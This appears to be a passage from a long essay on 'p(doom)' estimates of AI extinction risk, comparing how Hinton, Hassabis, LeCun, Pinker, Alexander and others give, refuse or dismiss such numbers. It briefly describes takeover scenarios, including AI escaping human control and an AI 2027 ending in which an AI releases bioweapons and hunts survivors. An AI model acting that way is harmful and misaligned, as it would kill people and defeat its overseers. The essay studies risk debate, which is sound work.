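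Other worried people see problems with his replacement question. It leaves open whether the policy would come from one government, an international treaty or the AI companies. Several weak measures might also work together when none would be enough alone. And a policy can only make extinction less likely, so someone has to decide whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or less, which requires probabilities again. One forum member thought this last objection was pedantic, like answering "replace the hinge" with a demand for the probability that a new hinge will fix the door. Another replied that doors are much easier to predict than the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France.

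Shapira has defended p(doom) in the same forum discussions. He grants that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone agreed that the risk was between 10% and 90%. But he says more than a third of his guests either give a tiny number or get stuck on what probability means. He describes a debate between Tegmark, who said above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said below 0.1%. Shapira found it much easier to see why they wanted different policies once they had given their numbers.

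Another forum member made a related point about safety researchers, who can be so cheerful in conversation that a listener takes them for optimists. They say "high" when asked how large the risk is, but a climate scientist might say the same about climate change. The listener has to ask for a number to learn that some of these researchers expect their own children to die. This is a good reason to ask for one, though a very rough answer is enough.

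### What one number hides

The forum writers also complain that it's unclear which event p(doom) covers. One has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at about zero because they think it would keep a few thousand people alive to study. Another describes someone who gives extinction 20% and AI takeover 50%, then offers 45% as a rough p(doom), which a stranger would take to mean a 45% chance that everyone dies.

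A single number also hides what the speaker assumes people will do. Suppose Maria thinks the risk is 5% if governments slow AI down and 40% if they don't, and that they are 90% likely to slow it down. Her p(doom) is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

Paul thinks the risk is 8.5% whatever governments do. Maria also gives 8.5%, but she has a strong reason to campaign for a slowdown and Paul has none.

Announcing a forecast can also change the outcome. One writer compares this to telling your wife there is an 8% chance you will divorce within five years. She may take the forecast as a lack of commitment and raise her own estimate to 14%, which raises yours. Similarly, a company head who publicly predicts that no rival will slow down tells those rivals what to expect from him.

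The usual reply is that hardly anyone can change the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point, so most of us can treat other people's decisions as facts to be forecast. This holds for individuals, but the audiences that matter for policy are governments and everyone who hears the forecast, who together can change the risk by more than that.

The same writer's last objection is that people who exchange conclusions may learn the wrong thing. He imagines a pessimist who starts out 99% sure of extinction, for no good reason, then studies a promising safety technique and drops to 90%. The technique has cut the pessimist's odds of extinction by a factor of 11, from 99:1 to 9:1. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and learned about the technique should drop by the same factor to 1:99, which is 1%. But if they hear only "90%", they will probably become more worried.

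### Hinton's 10%

Asked in an early interview for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton laughed, said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*). He later began to give figures. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, but called such numbers "just gut feelings".

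The day after Coxon and Hubinger's posts, the BBC asked Hinton about the 10% figure. *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as calling it "not an unreasonable estimate", then adding, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He reasoned that we have never created beings that may soon be smarter than us. Shendruk concludes from the same lack of precedent that the predictions are meaningless.

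In the same interview, Hinton said it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1%, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. This claim is harder to defend, because someone who says nobody knows the right number still needs evidence to rule out 1%. Hinton is also dismissing a figure close to the 2026 expert panel's median, which corresponds to a little over 1% for extinction by 2100.

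Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, and that his predictions had all been wrong. Hinton answered in an interview with *The Guardian*, which the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he wasn't making a prediction, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and that you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

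Huang and Hinton largely agree about where the number comes from, but they disagree about whether Hinton should use it anyway. His car example works only because 10% is a large number, since people get into cars every day knowing there is some small chance of a fatal crash. A listener who takes Hinton at his word and treats the 10% as a way of saying "serious" can no longer tell whether the risk is large enough to stay out of the car.

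Hinton also compares AI to a tiger cub, without using a percentage. Fortune quotes him as saying that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. Like Price, he asks people who feel safe to justify their confidence. They can still argue about how sure they need to be, but with this argument he doesn't have to defend the 10% figure.

### Hassabis and "non-zero"

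Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until 2026, when he announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He has refused to give a p(doom) for years. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he says a number would imply precision "that is not there". He calls the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and finds that sobering enough. Fridman had asked how likely human civilisation is to destroy itself, which could happen without AI, for example through nuclear war, but Hassabis answered about AI.

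Hassabis gave another reason on the *Hard Fork* podcast in 2024. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he said that Hinton and LeCun disagree, so evidently we don't know, and it is "nonsense to put a probability on it". Narayanan and Kapoor also cite disagreement, but as a reason to keep the estimates out of policy. Hassabis concludes that researchers should try to define the risks more precisely, and told Fridman that this probably needs ten times as much effort as it gets now.

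"Non-zero" is barely informative, because one in a trillion isn't zero either. "Non-negligible" is more informative, but we can't translate it into a percentage. Hassabis's call for more research doesn't narrow it down much, because research can be worth doing even when the risk is very low. He could believe the risk is 0.1% or 30% and ask for the same thing. He also told Fridman that he would be very worried about humanity's other problems if AI weren't coming, so he is cautious but doesn't want AI stopped.

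Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, takes the same position. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes her as saying "It's not zero" and reports her view that anything beyond that would be guessing. She thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk. She is just as unwilling to accept optimistic forecasts, such as Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, whereas some critics of false precision object to it in only one direction.

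Hassabis and Ibrahim work for a company that sells AI, and "non-zero" is a convenient answer for such a company because it sounds responsible without committing anyone to anything. We can't tell from outside whether they are really uncertain or have a number they would rather not share, which is another reason not to read much into a refusal.

### Official statements without numbers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Hassabis, Ibrahim, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, all signed it. The statement includes no probability and no claim that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill us.

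Some signatories give their own estimates, so the statement's lack of a number doesn't mean that everyone who signed it refuses to give one. Including a percentage would have required them to agree on an event, a deadline and a figure, and many would probably have disagreed about all three. Even someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% could sign the statement as written. In a population of 8.2 billion, that risk amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, around as many as the higher estimates for Covid-19.

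The second International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Bengio published in February 2026, also gives no probability of its own. It discusses scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It says experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause it but were improving in relevant ways. (The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came a few months later.) The report treats the lack of evidence as a dilemma for governments, because acting early may mean imposing measures that turn out to be useless, while proof may come too late if they wait for it.

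Worried people sometimes leave out a number without saying why. Christiano, who gave two percentages in 2023, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that humanity will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. He added that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), which quotes no figure from him. The lack of a figure is no reason to think he had become less worried since 2023.

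### The same reasons, different conclusions

The table compares each worried person's reason for distrusting the numbers with that of a sceptic.

| Worried person | Reason for distrusting the numbers | Sceptic with a similar reason | What the worried person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A feeling turned into a figure isn't a measurement | Gold | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone |
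| Forum writers | The number hides the event and what people will do about it | A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay | People can still choose to slow down |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people has no precedent | Shendruk | We should worry unless we can be very sure that we're safe |
| Hassabis | False precision, and experts disagree | Narayanan and Kapoor | The risk is probably non-negligible and needs far more research |
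| Ibrahim | Anything beyond "not zero" is a guess | Huang | It would be irresponsible not to discuss it |

Both sides also think that p(doom) is bad for discussion, but they worry that it draws attention away from different subjects. Harford complains that AI forecasts take attention that should go to nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises, and doubts that trading estimates is a good way to start a serious discussion. One forum writer leaves numbers out of his posts because about half the comments would otherwise be about the number. He wants readers to focus on his arguments about AI.

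None of the reasons in the third column implies that the risk is small, and none of those in the second implies that it is large. The last column shows where the worry comes from. Hinton could stop giving percentages and still argue that we don't know how to control something smarter than ourselves. The sceptics likewise need a separate argument, such as LeCun's claim that engineers will build AI in safe stages, to conclude that there is little to fear. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need one, since they are arguing about what governments may do.

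Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be worried about AI extinction or dismissive of it, and that 40% of worried people and 60% of dismissive people refuse to give a number. If the stranger refuses, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that they are worried falls only from 50% to 40%. If they then say something that worried people are ten times as likely to say, such as that safety research needs ten times the effort, it rises to 87%. The 40% and 60% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rates. If nearly all worried people gave numbers, a refusal would be much stronger evidence that someone is dismissive, but the examples here make that doubtful.

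Hassabis and the podcaster Masrani both object that a percentage makes a guess about AI look like a measurement. That objection alone doesn't show how worried either of them is. Masrani grouped the risk with the Rapture, while Hassabis went on to call it probably non-negligible.

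## Why both sides treat the three statements as one

One more question would distinguish Hassabis's position from Masrani's, but people rarely ask it. Those who give high estimates tend to collect numbers, so they find it hard to classify someone who gives none. Those who reject the high estimates usually have the same opponents, and they gain little by arguing with one another about exactly what is wrong with the estimates.

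### Lists with a space for a number

Lists of p(doom) values, such as PauseAI's, put a figure beside each name, with no way to record the view that nobody can justify a figure. To include someone who holds that view, a compiler has to turn their words into a number, which may be how LeCun's asteroid comparison became "below 0.01%". Hassabis's "non-zero" would have to be listed as "above 0%", which fits nearly everyone's view.

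Critics use the same format. Shendruk, who calls p(doom) meaningless, describes it as a scale from 0 for no risk to 100 for certain doom, under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". The heading is a joke about the AI industry, but it also suggests that people join the debate by picking a point on the scale. Anyone who won't pick one can then seem to be hiding a low number.

Writers also change numbers when they repeat them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) writes that LeCun thinks the probability is "effectively zero", citing a 2023 post by LeCun that the paper's reference list labels "P(doom) < 1%". Someone who says "below 1%" might agree with the superforecasters' 0.38%, while "below 0.01%" expresses far more confidence than theirs that extinction won't happen, and "effectively zero" sounds like a category dismissal. LeCun's apparent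 position therefore depends on which source a reader sees.

Leaving out people who refuse can distort a median too. Suppose a researcher asks 150 experts for a number and 100 give one, with the same spread that AI as Normal Technology reports for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament: a quarter at or below 0.25%, a median of 3%, and a quarter at or above 12%. The median for all 150 would be 0.25% if the 50 who refused would all have given very low numbers, and 12% if they would all have given very high ones. A reader who sees only the published 3% can't tell which is closer. And if the 50 have only ranges in mind, the whole group has no median.

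### One word for every critic

People who worry about AI often call all their critics sceptics. Field uses "AI risk skepticism" for doubt about the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, or for the belief that the risks are unfounded. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, someone who won't give a number and someone who calls it a film plot could all fit that definition. Field also compares this scepticism to scepticism about climate science, while accepting that undue alarm can do harm too. But rejecting well over a century of temperature records is very different from objecting that there are no records of AI extinction.

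A sceptic may be disputing the speed or scale of AI progress rather than the risk of extinction. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a common set of beliefs: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, will quickly become far more capable than any person, and will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a critic can accept the direction and doubt the rest. This critic might give extinction a tiny probability by 2035 and a substantial one by 2100, but a list without deadlines can include only one of those numbers.

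Group loyalty makes it harder to notice such differences. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed, and many who worked on AI policy objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as a sign of an identity-based conflict between people who worry most about AI's present effects and people who worry most about its future risks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. If a number signals loyalty, anyone who refuses to give one seems to be on the other side, even Yudkowsky.

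People also infer how likely someone thinks extinction is from the policies they support, but a person can oppose a precaution without thinking the risk is low. When Cowen argued for going ahead with AI, Alexander took him to be saying that everything would be fine, but one of Cowen's arguments would still work if the risk were 10%. Shapira makes a simpler mistake by grouping podcast guests who give a tiny number with those who get stuck on what probability means.

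### Field's survey

To find out why experts disagree so much about the risk, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how strongly they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field had taken the statements from objections raised in 42 interviews with AI experts. Each person then read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and rated the statements again, but the ratings changed very little.

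One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. People who knew less about it were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

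The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may come before the familiarity.

A few safety researchers could even account for most of the correlation. Field probably had scores from only seven of them, because each of their nine average scores, multiplied by seven, is almost exactly a whole number. They averaged 1.57 on the "overstated" statement, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, as people who use the term at work might be, these two differences would produce a correlation of about −0.21. Familiarity could then make almost no difference among the other respondents.

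Field sorts the experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Neither group corresponds to any of the three statements, because Field didn't ask for a probability or whether anyone could give one. The 43% who agreed that the risks are overstated may have meant different things. Someone who says 0.01% could agree, as could someone who thinks every estimate is baseless, or someone who says 5% and has Yampolskiy's much higher estimate in mind. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

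Their written comments are more revealing. One person named as the top misconception the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another said nobody with "a scientific brain" would extrapolate from a graph, and that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich. That is a reason to distrust all forecasts, including reassuring ones. A third thought neural networks could never lead to AI that beats the best human scientists, which would rule out one route to extinction. These people might well have given the same score to every statement about risk. Field could have told them apart by asking for a probability, with "nobody can give one" as an option, and then asking what would change their minds.

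### What the critics have in common

Critics have their own reasons for not drawing these distinctions. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writes that stories of AI taking over are based "less on science than science fiction". He also complains that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including those that release models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on open models too, but because they think the estimates behind them are unreliable. Someone trying to defeat a licensing law has little reason to separate these arguments, since either could win the votes.

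In March 2023 Cowen posted a passage by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), adding that Pinker was harsh "but my view is not far from his". Pinker complains that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another", which is an argument for a low probability. Cowen's main argument that year was that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, which ought to make him doubt Pinker's confidence as much as anyone else's. The post was still friendly because the two agreed about whom to criticise.

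Hanania is an odder ally because his calculation in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* gave a 12% risk of extinction. A reader would probably still group him with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, especially after seeing that title. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he calls them "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive" and says that talking to them shifted his views.

Treating the three statements as one also makes it easy to retreat. A critic can tell a friendly audience that AI extinction is a fantasy, claim only that nobody can put a number on it when a well-informed opponent objects, and go back to calling it a fantasy once the opponent leaves. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move the motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle whose owners lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and ran to a fortified mound (the motte) when enemies came. A person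 can do this without being dishonest if they don't notice that the claim has changed.

People who give high estimates can do it too. Hinton did when he answered Huang's attack on his 10% estimate by saying it wasn't a prediction.

### People who make more than one of the statements

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea was "complete B.S." These remarks sound like a category dismissal, but his comparison with an asteroid gives the risk a small probability. The statements are compatible if "ridiculous" is an emphatic way of saying "very unlikely". LeCun's reliance on engineers to make AI safe suggests that it is, since their work would be unnecessary if the danger were impossible.

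The *Journal* had also asked whether AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger us, so LeCun could give a higher probability for a later date without contradicting himself. His answer, "complete B.S.," is harder to reconcile with his admission that his own design for safe AI was untested.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that Khan's 15% is "about a thousandfold higher" than what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. This implies a threshold of about 0.015% for using the word, which can look like their own estimate of the risk. They can set such a threshold while thinking that nobody has a good estimate, just as a doctor can call 40°C a high fever without knowing a patient's temperature.

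The threshold also makes sense. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 15% risk means 1.2 billion expected deaths, which is high for an optimist's estimate. A 0.015% risk means 1.2 million, about as many people as die on the world's roads each year. The remark assumes that 15% and 0.015% mean different things, but Narayanan and Kapoor never said such numbers were meaningless.

Some of their other choices may lead readers towards a low number. They compare AI extinction with aliens landing on Earth, and contrast planning for economic disruption with "staving off killer robots". Most readers already think an alien landing is very unlikely and may transfer that judgement to AI. An example readers have no opinion about, such as whether a sealed box contains a coin, would have avoided this and shown just as well that a number needs evidence.

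| Speaker | Small probability | Refusal to quantify | Category dismissal | Are the statements compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid | Any guess is a wild one | "Preposterously ridiculous" | Partly, but someone who can only guess wildly can't be sure of odds as long as an asteroid's |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None, only a threshold for "techno-optimist" | The estimates are too unreliable for policy | A passing mention of "killer robots" | Yes |
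| Marcus | AI won't kill everyone by 2030 | None | "Absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" | Yes, if the fantasies are about the next few years |
| Hanania | None, since he gives 12% | Says he "just made up" his probabilities | Calls AI doomerism science fiction | Yes, if he means the detailed stories and not the general risk |

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker has made all three kinds of statement, and his long public argument with Scott Alexander shows how hard they are to answer together. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker listed "robots that will enslave us" among a growing number of fashionable menaces, under a picture of placards announcing the end of the world in years from 1934 to 2017. This argument from a reference class supports a low probability.

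On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He apologised for any offence and said he had never called Alexander names, but he stood by his view that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the AI that consumes our bodies as raw materials for paperclips. He also set out four arguments, which Alexander replied to on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

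Pinker had turned down the debate partly because he thinks such events reduce a complex issue to two sides. The Munk Debate of 2023 is an example. The audience in Toronto voted for or against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. People could vote against it because they agreed with LeCun that an asteroid was a more likely threat, because they thought nobody knew the risk, or because they found the whole idea silly. Support fell from 67% to 64%, which gave LeCun and Mitchell the win, but nobody could tell from the vote which of their arguments had worked.

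Letters should make it easier to discuss one claim at a time. In the first of his four arguments, Pinker said that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that keeps rising until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, a takeover is less likely, which is a reason to assign extinction a small probability.

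Alexander answers the first half of the argument well. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and other researchers have found it in rats, primates and birds. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason why it would stop just below human ability.

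Pinker's record on this question is poor. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a 2022 exchange in which Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander recalls that Pinker guessed bigger models would keep making such blunders. GPT-4 fixed one of the best-known ones, a failure to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and it has improved enormously since.

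The second half of Pinker's argument is stronger. Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But mathematicians don't need to observe anything to prove a theorem. An AI designing a deadly virus might still need slow laboratory experiments, however clever it was.

Even if Alexander completely won the argument about intelligence, risk estimates might change little. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If all the risk they saw came from such AI, raising that 90% to 100% would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Someone who gave such AI a 20% chance would have to multiply their risk estimate by five, so the argument matters much more to people who doubt that such AI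 will ever exist. Pinker may be one of them, but people with low and high estimates usually disagree mainly about the later steps.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, picks out two other points from the exchange. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply protects us somewhat, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. This is a real disagreement about one of those later steps. Pinker also dismissed Alexander's estimate of 25% to 30% as "moods with decimal points", which is a refusal to quantify.

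| Pinker's claim | Kind of statement | What would answer it | Alexander's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence isn't one quantity that rises to omniscience | Reason for a small probability | Evidence that AI gets better at most things together, and that this gives it power | Each generation of models has been better at most things |
| AI needs chips and electricity from people | Reason for a small probability | Evidence that people could lose or give up control of them | People will hand over control |
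| Most doomer scenarios are preposterous | Category dismissal, or a small probability for each scenario | A route to extinction whose steps are possible | Challenges Pinker to defend this in public |
| Alexander's estimate is a mood with decimal points | Refusal to quantify | A good method for getting the number, or a defence of rough credences | Defends rough credences in general |

Pinker and Alexander come closest to answering each other in the first two rows. They don't answer each other in the last row, because Alexander's defence of rough credences shows that a person may reasonably have one, but not that 25% is a good one. Pinker could accept the defence and still say the number expresses a mood. Alexander could then agree that it partly does, as Hubinger or Hinton might, and ask Pinker what mood his own position expresses.

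Pinker's November essay contains the start of an answer. He points out that Alexander has put the probability of AI extinction between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. This doesn't contradict the remark about moods, because someone who thinks a number is baseless can still show what it would imply. But the comparison is funny only to readers who think extinction is obviously less likely than Rubio's nomination, and that is a judgement about probability that Pinker would have to defend. The comparison is also between an event with a date and one without, since Pinker notes that Alexander hasn't said when extinction would happen.

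The essay opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker notes that the scenario's writers considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year. But in the passage he quotes, people die in 2030, so 2027 can't be the date for extinction.

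Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker used that question as the heading above the passage about drones. Many readers will share Pinker's disbelief, and every detail does make this particular story less likely. But critics such as Marcus have asked for an account of how AI could kill everyone. A forecaster who leaves out the details seems to have no mechanism, but including them makes the forecast read like a thriller. Nobody expects the whole story to come true, so the fair test of a scenario like this is whether each step is possible.

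Some of the quarrel is about why people fear AI, not about any of the three statements. Alexander accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are men or live unconventional lives. Pinker replied that he had mainly contributed arguments. If such claims were true, they might explain why someone believes in the danger, but the danger could still be real.

Alexander and Pinker differ less in their recommendations than in their language. Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. This slightly oversimplifies their positions, because according to the letter Alexander also wants limits on computing power and, if alignment research fails, a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm. Still, nobody could infer from their support for regulation that one of them puts the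 risk at 25% to 30% and the other calls most of the scenarios preposterous.

The argument then reached a wider audience in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker. Its blurb lists three questions: whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the "precise-sounding estimates" come from. Because all three appear under one title, a listener who agrees with Pinker that the estimates are imprecise could easily take that as evidence about whether intelligence brings a desire for power, which it is not.

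### When lumping them together does no harm

The best defence of ignoring these differences is that they often don't affect decisions. After hearing any of the three statements, a minister who thinks that supporters of a restriction must justify it should vote against the $12 trillion precaution and for an early warning system whose other benefits cover its cost. The minister doesn't need to know which statement is right, and neither does a voter choosing between two candidates who disagree only about these two measures.

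Finding out what people mean also takes time. A party manager counting votes on an AI bill may have to ask hundreds of legislators, most of whom have never thought about imprecise credences. Field's results suggest that a rough label is often good enough, because people who think AI is a controllable tool also tend to think the risks are overstated and to want faster progress. A guess based on the label will be wrong about some people but right more often than chance.

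This defence works only if the manager sorts people by how they will vote. Sorting them by whether they give a number would put Hassabis and Yudkowsky with the opponents of action. The defence also depends on the decision rule people use, since under maximin those who make the three statements would no longer all vote the same way.

The label can also go out of date. Suppose an AI system does something ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Someone who started at 0.38% should now be at about 3.7%, well above the break-even probability of 1.5%. If they go by expected value, they should change their vote. Someone who started with a range of 0.01% to 10% would still have a range that includes 1.5%, and the person who calls the scenario fiction may not change their view at all.
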